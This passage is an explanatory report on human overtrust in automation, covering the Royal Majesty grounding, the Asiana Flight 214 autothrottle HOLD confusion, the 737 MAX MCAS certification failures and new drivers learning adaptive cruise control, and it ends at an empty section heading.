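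Lützhöft and Dekker go further and argue that the officers missed no warnings, because nothing seemed like a warning to them at the time. This is persuasive for most of the voyage but less so for the last two hours. By then the second officer had evidence that did not depend on GPS, and the ship's written procedures told him to call the master if an expected navigation mark failed to appear. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that he may have seen no difference between reporting the BB buoy and reporting that the ship had passed its position. Even so, his answer kept the master from learning that the buoy had not been sighted, so his overtrust in the display affected the master's chance to intervene as well as his own.

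STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought them and no international rule required them. The courses might not have covered this failure, because STN Atlas's designers did not expect the receiver to send dead-reckoning positions labelled as GPS. A course could still have taught the officers what the alarm compared and why they needed an independent check.

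### Recommended changes

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to STN Atlas called for bridge systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew to changes in their accuracy or mode. Because the equipment varies from ship to ship, it also called for a failure analysis of each finished installation, covering how each part could fail and affect the rest. In a separate letter, the NTSB asked Raytheon to make its receivers identify their mode and to replace the one-second chirp with an alarm that continues until someone silences it. The NTSB also asked the standards bodies to provide an explicit way to label dead-reckoning positions.

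Later standards include similar measures. A later version of the data standard added a mode indicator with a code for dead reckoning, according to Logiqx, a website that documents GPS data. The site attributes the indicator to the needs of US aviation, so the change may be unrelated to the Royal Majesty. The International Maritime Organization's *Resolution MSC.401(95)* (2015) says that ships' receivers should be able to check independent position sources against one another.

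The NTSB told the cruise line to give officers formal initial and refresher training and to make sure they used more than one source to determine the ship's position. It asked the US Coast Guard to seek international training requirements for integrated bridges and to check that officers on foreign passenger ships understood how their systems could fail. Eleven years later, the NTSB (2008) was still asking the Coast Guard to propose mandatory training on these systems.

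## The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul with 307 people on board, hit a seawall just short of a runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously hurt. The weather was clear and the automation worked as Boeing had designed it. Like the officers of the Royal Majesty, who did not know that their receiver had changed mode, the pilot did not know that the aircraft had stopped controlling its own speed, although he had caused the mode change himself by pulling back two levers. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) is the official account, and Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints long extracts from the full report.

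Three pilots were in the cockpit. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus A320 captain still training on the 777. The instructor beside him commanded the flight and monitored the approach. He had more than 3,200 hours on the 777, but this was his first trip as an instructor. A relief first officer sat behind them as an observer. AIN's *Asiana 214* (2014) gives the trainee 33 hours on the 777, while Robert Sumwalt, who was on the NTSB's board at the time of the crash, gives him 45 in a later article for Informa Markets. Either figure equals about three or four flights of this length.

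### The autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director

On the 777, the autopilot moves the surfaces that raise or lower the nose and bank the wings. The autothrottle moves the two thrust levers, which set engine power. The flight director calculates the pitch (nose angle) and bank that would keep the aircraft on its chosen path, and displays them as bars in front of each pilot. The autopilot follows this guidance, and a pilot flying by hand can follow the bars. Each pilot has a separate flight director switch. The pilots choose modes and enter target speeds and altitudes on a shared panel.

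Either pitch or thrust can control an aircraft's speed. If thrust stays constant, the aircraft slows when the nose rises and speeds up when it drops, so the autopilot can hold a speed with pitch alone. Alternatively, the autopilot can use pitch to control the flight path while the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed. The autothrottle does this only in speed mode. In flight level change mode, used to climb or descend to a selected altitude, the autopilot holds the speed with pitch and the autothrottle sets the thrust needed. A pilot who knows only that the autothrottle is on can't tell what is controlling the speed, because that depends on the modes of both systems.

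In HOLD mode, the autothrottle stops moving the levers, which stay where the pilot leaves them. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains the purpose in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (Cox, 2014). Boeing wanted pilots to be able to adjust thrust by hand without first disconnecting the autothrottle. During a flight level change, the autothrottle goes to HOLD if the pilot overrides the levers, and in a descent it also does so when they reach idle. It stays in HOLD until one of the following happens:

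- The aircraft reaches the selected altitude.
- A pilot selects a new mode.
- A pilot turns off the switches that arm the autothrottle.
- A pilot pushes the thrust past its limit.
- The autopilot and both flight directors are off at the same time.

The autothrottle also has a protective feature that pilots call wakeup. If the speed stays below a minimum for one second, a disconnected autothrottle comes back on and adds thrust. Wakeup did not work in HOLD, so, as Sumwalt points out, a pilot who left the autothrottle connected in HOLD lost this protection, while a pilot who disconnected it with the switch on the levers kept it.

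### From flight level change to HOLD

The approach had problems before the autothrottle changed mode. A controller told the crew to keep 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and their settings left the aircraft about 400 feet too high at that point. The radio beam that normally gives vertical guidance was out of service. In a simulator, test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could not make a stable approach from that position without exceeding Asiana's limits on the rate of descent.

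The trainee wanted to descend faster and selected flight level change. But he had already set the panel to 3,000 feet, the altitude the aircraft would climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb. The nose rose and the thrust levers moved forward. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD. The sequence took about seven seconds. He had not announced that he had selected flight level change, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. HOLD appeared in green on both pilots' displays, with a box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

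A few seconds later the trainee called for "flight director off". Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off for a visual approach and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot already disconnected, having both off at once would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, with a target of 137 knots. Both pilots later said that the instructor had followed the practice, but the recorded data show that he switched off only the trainee's flight director. According to *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the NTSB's hearing, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle. A pilot could easily be unaware that the switches affected the engines as well as the display.

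| Time before impact | Approximate height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 seconds | 1,550 feet | 172 knots | Trainee selects flight level change |
| 81 seconds | 1,500 feet | 169 knots | Trainee disconnects the autopilot, then pulls the levers to idle |
| 35 seconds | 500 feet | 137 knots | Speed is on target, but the levers are still at idle |
| 19 seconds | 219 feet | 122 knots | Aircraft is well below the correct path |
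| 11 seconds | 124 feet | 114 knots | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 seconds | 90 feet | 110 knots | Instructor pushes the levers forward |
| 0 seconds | Seawall | 106 knots | Impact |

At 500 feet, the height at which Asiana required a stable approach, the speed was exactly right and the aircraft was close to the correct path, but both were changing quickly. The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700, and its engines were at idle. As it sank below the path, the trainee raised the nose. The autothrottle would have added thrust to maintain the speed if it had been in speed mode, but it was in HOLD, so the aircraft slowed.

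If wakeup had worked in HOLD, the autothrottle would probably have started adding thrust about 20 seconds before impact. With the flaps in their landing position, wakeup's minimum speed was 124 knots, 8 knots below the reference landing speed of 132 knots. The airplane slowed from 130 to 122 knots between 26 and 19 seconds before impact, so it probably passed 124 knots about 21 seconds before impact, and the autothrottle would have responded one second later. The NTSB also estimated 20 seconds, which it thought might have been enough to prevent the crash.

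### What the trainee believed

The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle would always hold the selected speed as long as it was on. He thought that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle would take over again once the pilot let go. He also thought it did not matter whether he had selected flight level change, because he had since disconnected the autopilot. He expected the autothrottle to apply full thrust if the speed fell to its minimum, like a protection he knew from the Airbus. He knew what the autothrottle was for and had roughly the right idea of wakeup, but he was wrong about how its behavior depended on the autopilot's mode and on whether he moved the levers himself.

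When investigators asked how confident he was in his understanding of these systems, he said he was not confident and needed to study more. If he felt that way before the crash, he did not overestimate his general understanding, although he did overtrust the autothrottle. But he gave this answer after the crash, when almost anyone in his position would have felt less sure. Any general doubt he had beforehand did not make him question what he believed about the autothrottle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*, he also said he could not admit to doubts about his abilities, because other pilots at the airline had made the same kind of landing.

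### What Asiana and Boeing told pilots

According to Cox, many 777 pilots misunderstood HOLD because Boeing's operations manual was unclear about it, Asiana's training slides left it out, and the simulator session demonstrated wakeup without showing when it would not work. That session probably made pilots trust the protection more. Asiana's chief 777 pilot said that the manual contained the information and that he thought the airline's pilots knew it, but that it was not part of their training.

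The trainee may have heard about the limit anyway. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports that one of Asiana's ground instructors said he had warned a class that included the trainee. The autothrottle had not held speed for this instructor three times. He taught his students about it but called it an "anomaly", although the autothrottle had worked as designed. Asiana did not change its training materials or ask Boeing for an explanation.

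After the crash, investigators asked four of Asiana's 777 instructors what the autothrottle would do in almost exactly this sequence. Two correctly said it would go to HOLD and stay there. One said it would stay in speed mode and move the levers forward again once the pilot let go, and the fourth did not know. Another instructor, who had been teaching Asiana pilots in the simulator since 2006, said he did not learn until Boeing updated its manual in 2012 that HOLD gave no low-speed protection. These interviews probably overstate what instructors knew before the crash, because one captain who correctly answered a question about HOLD said he had learned the answer only afterwards.

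Pilots outside Asiana were also confused. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle of a Boeing 787, which follows essentially the same logic, did not hold speed in HOLD. Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787 manuals. Sumwalt wrote in his partial dissent from the NTSB's report that Boeing did nothing for the 777, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the simulator instructor's account of the 2012 update. Four years after the crash, Sumwalt asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether wakeup would work in HOLD, and the captain answered incorrectly.

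Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, concluded that the crew had over-relied on automated systems "without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014). The evidence supports him, but poor documentation explains much of the crew's incomplete understanding, so better manuals and training were at least as important as teaching pilots to doubt themselves.

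### Fatigue, monitoring and manual flying

The NTSB also named other causes. Its statement of probable cause lists the badly managed descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. The contributing factors it lists are the complexity of the automation and its poor documentation, nonstandard communication between the pilots, the trainee's inadequate preparation for visual approaches, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and fatigue.

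The aircraft crashed at 03:30 Seoul time, according to FlightGlobal (2014), and the trainee had slept less than he needed. Fatigue probably slowed the crew's reactions and made them less likely to notice the display. But it doesn't explain the trainee's belief about HOLD well, since at least one instructor made the same wrong prediction in an interview with investigators.

Poor monitoring is harder to separate from the trainee's false belief. The instructor did not check the airspeed for at least 17 seconds, and the trainee did not check it for at least 24. William Bramble, who led the human-performance work with Cox, argued that people look where they expect to find something useful. Both pilots thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they had reason to watch the flight path instead, which they knew was wrong. Long experience of autothrottles that hold speed reliably may also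 have made them less likely to check the airspeed. But complacency alone does not explain the crash well, because the trainee's interview suggests that he did not know about the limit. The crash is therefore stronger evidence of partial understanding than the grounding of the Royal Majesty is.

Weak manual flying also contributed. Asiana wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until about 1,000 feet. This was the trainee's first visual approach without vertical guidance outside the simulator. He also did not trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column, so he was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at approach speed, and the extra few pounds as the aircraft slowed were hard to notice. The NTSB thought a pilot with more practice flying the 777 by hand would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power.

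The crew's misunderstanding explains less about the last 20 seconds. At about 200 feet, the instructor saw the speed was 120 knots and thought the autothrottle might not be working. He could then have fixed the problem by pushing the levers forward, without understanding HOLD, but he took more than ten seconds to do so. Each pilot seems to have thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. Their failure to abandon it at 500 feet was more ordinary, since crews across the industry continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to a landing.

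### Boeing's objection

Wings Magazine's *Pilot mismanagement cause of Flight 214 crash* (2014) calls it unusual for the NTSB to fault the complexity of an aircraft that had been in service for 18 years. Boeing rejected the finding that its design had contributed to the crash and pointed to the system's safety record. Cox told the NTSB hearing that Boeing had used the same autothrottle logic on all its wide-body aircraft since the early 1980s.

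That record is good evidence that HOLD rarely leads to a crash, but much weaker evidence that pilots understand it. A pilot who misunderstands it gets into serious trouble only if the autothrottle is in HOLD near the ground and nobody notices the speed in time. On almost every flight, somebody notices and adds thrust. The three times the autothrottle surprised Asiana's ground instructor would all count as safe flights in Boeing's statistics, although he still did not understand what had happened.

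Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the airspeed but argued that the design was also at fault. According to KQED, the airline said its pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Sumwalt wanted the NTSB to recommend a redesign of wakeup but lost the vote three to one. He says that Boeing made the change a few years later and that wakeup now works in HOLD. This protects pilots who never learn about the exception.

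### Mode confusion in earlier studies

Researchers had been studying this kind of mistake, called mode confusion, for more than twenty years. Rosenkrans (2008) gives the term two meanings. A crew may be wrong about which mode the automation is in, or may know the mode but not understand what the automation does in it. The pilots of Flight 214 had both problems. They did not notice that the autothrottle was in HOLD mode, and the trainee would not have understood the consequences even if he had noticed it.

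*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports three studies of pilots who flew, or were training to fly, the Boeing 737-300. All three were about the flight management system, which includes the computer that stores the route, the panel for choosing modes, and the automatic control of path and speed.

The researchers first sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Of those who replied, 67 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them and 45 per cent that there were modes or features they did not understand. Only 15 per cent of the pilots responded, so these figures may not represent the airline's pilots as a whole. The pilots' descriptions are more useful, and 28 of them concerned modes that changed without a direct command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reached a target altitude or its speed left the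 permitted range.

Sarter then observed ten crews during 15 simulator training sessions. The pilots learned standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions many could not explain why those procedures worked. They also treated the mode panel and the keyboard for programming the route as separate systems, although settings on one affect the other. For instance, if a pilot programs a descent on the keyboard but nobody sets a lower altitude on the panel, the aircraft stays level. Surveyed pilots also said this had surprised them.

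In the third study, 20 pilots each flew a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, averaging about 1,000 hours on highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had problems with each of seven less common tasks.

One of these tasks resembled the Asiana crash, except that the danger was too much thrust instead of too little. Sarter and Woods asked pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again if a pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot must also disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step, though three realized their mistake when asked directly about the autothrottle. Of the four who answered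 correctly at once, one did not know why the step was necessary. The pilots knew that pulling the levers back reduces thrust, but most did not consider what the autothrottle would do next.

Distraction and a busy cockpit cannot explain most of these errors, because the pilots had time to answer and the researchers asked about the automation directly. The display did cause trouble in another task, where the vertical guidance indicators disappeared from the screen when the signal failed. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the screen.

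Experience gave pilots only a limited advantage. Sarter and Woods found major differences between experienced pilots and trainees on only three tasks, although the experienced pilots were also much less likely to forget to engage a mode. In Mauro and colleagues' study of automation surprises, captains did no better than less experienced first officers.

### Whether pilots knew about their gaps

The survey suggests that pilots become more confident with experience. Among those with less than 1,200 hours on the 737-300, 28 per cent disagreed that there were still modes or features they did not understand, compared with 67 per cent of those with more. The more experienced pilots probably did understand more, but the simulator study found so many gaps in the knowledge of pilots with about 1,000 hours that some of this confidence was probably unjustified.

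Sarter and Woods cautiously drew a similar conclusion. Pilots had more problems in the simulator, and more serious ones, than the researchers would have expected from the surveys. One comment afterwards was "I never knew that I did not know this." However, the comparison is indirect because the survey questions were about the whole system, and the researchers did not ask pilots in the simulator study how sure they were of each answer. Mauro and colleagues' study has the same weakness.

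Sarter and Woods suggest several reasons for the miscalibration. Pilots can avoid the parts they don't understand by using a few familiar modes, and the situations that would expose a gap are rare. Even when such a situation occurs, the displays may not give pilots enough information to realize that their mental model was wrong. In a 2012 study that Bramble cited, 60 per cent of pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown passengers for about three months. Pilots may come to feel comfortable without having met the exceptions.

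### Training since the crash

The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot make rules. In a letter to Asiana, it recommended that pilots fly manually more often and follow the rules for announcing mode changes more closely, and that experienced instructors supervise new ones. It also asked the airline to tell pilots to turn off both flight directors after disconnecting the autopilot on a visual approach, unless they were following the guidance. Doing so on Flight 214 would have restored automatic speed control, even if nobody in the cockpit knew why.

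The FAA had already revised its training rules in 2013 to require more manually flown maneuvers, and had separately encouraged airlines to let pilots practise manual flying on ordinary flights. These measures help pilots control an aircraft after the automation has surprised them, but don't teach them when a surprise is likely.

Later guidance deals more directly with modes. Thailand's aviation regulator issued *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects* (CAAT, 2023). A regional safety advisory from ICAO (2022), the United Nations aviation agency, recommends that pilots confirm each input with the other pilot before activating it and then monitor the result. If the aircraft still does not do what they expect, they may need to turn off all the automation and fly by hand. Confirming inputs this way could have prompted the trainee to announce flight level change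 and given the instructor a chance to notice that the selected altitude was above them. It would have helped less with HOLD, because a pilot can read the word aloud and still believe that the autothrottle is protecting the speed.

According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots don't need to know how engineers built the automation, but they do need to know where it gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are. A course on HOLD would have to teach that the autothrottle controls neither thrust nor speed in that mode, even when the panel shows a speed target. Sarter and Woods recommended teaching pilots the overall structure of the system as well as individual procedures. They also recommended continuing training after pilots qualify, with simulated flights designed to reveal mistakes that ordinary flying hides. A simulator session on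 wakeup could do this by having pilots predict what will happen in HOLD before they see it.

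## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The supervisor of an automated system can also be an institution. The FAA decides whether a new airliner may enter service and can ground it afterwards. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Two 737 MAXs later crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In each case a sensor gave a false reading, and an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

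The FAA then asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team's 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Christopher Hart, who had led the NTSB when it reported on the Asiana crash, chaired the team. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) sets out its findings.

### How MCAS worked and how it grew

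The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

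The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker used two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back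 on the control column.

The higher limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, by which time it would have moved

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees.

At the same rate, MCAS would reach the old limit of 0.6 degrees in about two seconds and then stop, however slowly the pilots reacted. It would take about nine seconds to reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who needed ten seconds to react would face more than twice the movement that Boeing had assumed. Flight recorder data from the two accidents show that the first MCAS movements lasted nine and ten seconds.

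### Assessments that each looked acceptable

Boeing certified the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, it had to assess the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. It had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review. But the sensors did affect MCAS. Several other assessments had gaps of this kind:

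| Subject | Why the assessment looked acceptable | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | They were the same as on the previous 737 | A new function now depended on them |
| MCAS software | Boeing had analysed the high-speed version, which it considered the critical one | The low-speed version it added later |
| Sensor failures | Boeing had analysed the worst case, with one sensor lost and the other wrong | One wrong sensor triggering MCAS |
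| Unwanted activation | Boeing had tested it with pilots in a simulator | The other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off |
| Repeated activation | It was no worse than a single one if pilots fully corrected each movement | Pilots who corrected only part of it |

The worst-case analysis shows how a cautious method can miss a hazard. Boeing had already rated a double sensor failure as catastrophic, so it did not update that analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS used only one sensor at a time, which made a single failure much more dangerous, and single failures are far more common than double ones. As an invented example, suppose each sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors will do so on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights.

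In the simulator, Boeing reproduced only the stabilizer movement that MCAS would cause. On the accident flights, the false angle-of-attack reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concludes that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

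Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity, partly because it expected pilots to recognize and correct the problem quickly. That rating did not require a second sensor. The assumption that pilots would react quickly therefore helped to justify a design in which one faulty sensor could cause an activation that they would have to correct.

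For more extreme maneuvers, Boeing rated the failure "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Its analysis included a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range at all, so the failure itself could have a probability of 1 in 10,000:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

JATR said this was not the industry's standard approach. The calculation also gives no protection in ordinary flight after takeoff, where both accidents began.

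JATR found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a "complete and integrated function". The safety analyses spanned several documents, some of which reused parts of the previous 737's assessment. A reviewer could have found each document reasonable without learning how a single faulty sensor would affect the aircraft.

### The four-second assumption

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which typically allows one second to recognize a failure and three more to react. The guidance set how long test pilots should wait before recovering, but manufacturers seem to have used it to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. JATR found no studies supporting these figures. It traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which failure is coming, and a NASA study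 found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds could be too short. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognize the problem quickly enough. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

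The Ethiopian crew's experience shows why delay mattered. After the second activation they appear to have switched off the electric stabilizer controls, as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold it level. They could still move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, but JATR notes that this takes more force at higher speeds and when the aircraft is further out of trim. Recorder data suggest that the electric controls later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

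### Partial understanding spread across an organization

JATR concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. Different groups within the agency had different pieces of the information. According to Courthouse News, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes to MCAS, while certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. Broderick, in *JATR*, similarly reports that the agency had first-hand knowledge of critical changes, but that poor paperwork kept out experts who might have examined MCAS more closely.

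On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. JATR thought the FAA's training board would not have known that its information was incomplete.

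The supervisor in the earlier invented example knew the parts of a system better than the links between them. At the FAA, different people knew different parts. Each could have judged their own knowledge accurately even though nobody understood the whole. The Changed Product Rule did not require anyone to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. The FAA also had very few human-factors specialists, who might have asked what pilots would see and hear when a sensor failed.

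Knowledge of MCAS was fragmented within Boeing too. The MAX's chief project engineer later said that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble. Six months later, when someone else asked about faulty sensor data, a Boeing engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it had no such protection. That reply is the case's clearest example of misplaced confidence about how two subsystems work together.

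### Delegation, staffing and pressure

The FAA lets qualified manufacturers approve parts of their own aircraft on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. At first it kept the right to approve safety documents that covered MCAS, but it later delegated that too. In January 2017 the FAA rejected one of these documents because the document needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

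Delegation is common around the world, and JATR did not think that much delegation was unsafe in itself, as long as the regulator stayed involved. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, only 24 of them engineers, compared with about 1,500 in the Boeing organization that did the delegated work. The FAA office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, some of them new, with limited experience. JATR believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS.

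JATR also found signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing employees who did this work. Boeing's procedures required them to try to solve problems internally before involving the FAA's experts, and to submit a summary of any technical conversation they had with the agency. The FAA had already made a formal finding about pressure, based on interviews. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but they did not always tell it what they knew. At least four of them had prepared, reviewed or received the documents that mentioned the ten-second test.

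### Overtrust or missing information

Much of what the FAA did not know was information that Boeing had not shared. This included detailed hazard assumptions, which Boeing kept in internal documents, and the ten-second test. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the inspector general also faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents about changes that significantly increased MCAS's power.

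In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. One wrote that stressing that it was new could bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, including its expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in flight tests. That may be true, but those staff could have seen MCAS working normally without learning that one faulty sensor could trigger it.

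Withheld information only partly explains the FAA's overtrust. The four-second assumption was based on the FAA's own guidance, and the agency could have checked whether research supported it. The agency also relied on Boeing to finish safety reviews of a function that the FAA did not understand well. But FAA staff did raise concerns that the MAX's many small changes might together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require anyone to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted that answer in January 2016.

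The FAA overtrusted its certification process and the pilots' ability to make up for failures, but its ignorance of the redesign was mostly due to missing information. It is harder to say whether its staff also overestimated their own understanding, because nobody seems to have asked them beforehand how well they understood MCAS. JATR reports that FAA staff had "no doubt" that the MAX qualified as a change to an existing aircraft, but this was a judgment about which rules applied, and JATR agreed that the agency had followed them.

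The office's small staff may explain why the agency delegated so much. Complacency is another plausible explanation, since US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The House Committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blames "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. Two senior Republicans on the committee said in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process but now needed to reconsider the assumptions behind it. JATR's findings support the Republicans' point about the rules, though an agency that follows its rules can still be too close to a manufacturer.

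### The pilots

The pilots' case is different because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals, so they could not have learned what it did by studying harder. On Asiana Flight 214, by contrast, the manual did describe the mode that surprised the crew, although unclearly. A 737 MAX pilot who felt well prepared was making a reasonable judgment from incomplete information, and calling that overconfidence would misplace the blame.

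Pilots could sometimes intervene successfully without understanding MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They noticed that the stabilizer kept moving and switched off its electric controls. When the captain switched them back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched them off again and the crew adjusted the stabilizer with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. Their success does not justify Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately, because this crew did not do so either.

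### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

The FAA's review of the redesigned MAX (2022) lists three safety issues with the original MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabilizer. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and shut down if they disagree, which is roughly the protection the Boeing engineer had thought it already had. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX.

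According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the agency also appointed an independent board of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign. Pilots' reaction time was one of the assumptions that most needed an independent test, but the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during recertification, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

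To prevent similar gaps in other aircraft, JATR recommended that regulators assume any change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It also recommended that reviewers examine existing parts that could affect a new function, which would have brought the angle-of-attack sensors into the MCAS review. JATR wanted the FAA to reject a function's description if it was scattered across several documents, and manufacturers to have safety teams independent of their designers. The NTSB recommended testing assumptions about pilots against all the alerts a failure could cause, and designing displays that show crews which action is most urgent.

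Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. When they make a significant change to an existing airliner, they must assess how failures would affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment if the design changes again.

JATR had also urged the FAA to modernize its general rule on system safety, as a working group had recommended in 2001. The FAA issued the new rule in August 2024, effective the following month. The requirement that no single failure may have catastrophic results is now in the regulation itself, not just in guidance. That protection still depends on someone recognizing that the result would be catastrophic, and Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major".

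## New owners of cars with adaptive cruise control

Car owners get far less preparation for supervising automation than airline pilots do. Many start using it without training and learn what it can do as they drive. Adaptive cruise control is useful for studying how well people learn this way, because researchers can find people who have just bought their first car with it and test them again over the following months.

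### What the system does and what it misses

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed and following gap the driver has chosen. After slowing behind another vehicle, it speeds up again once that vehicle leaves the lane. It does not steer. It may fail to detect a motorcycle, a stopped vehicle or a car near the edge of the lane, and it does not react to objects such as traffic cones. On a curve, it can lose track of the car ahead or slow down for a truck in the next lane.

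Researchers test separately whether drivers know what the system does (its functions) and where it stops working (its limitations). Drivers see the functions on almost every trip. They discover a limitation only under specific conditions, such as coming up behind a slow motorcycle, that don't occur on most trips.

Drivers must also combine two facts to recognize some limitations. Suppose a car is following another at 65 miles per hour with its cruise control set to 70, and the car in front changes lanes to avoid a slow motorcycle. The driver may know that the system speeds up when the lane clears and that it can miss motorcycles, without realizing that the car is about to accelerate towards one.

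### Six months with a new car

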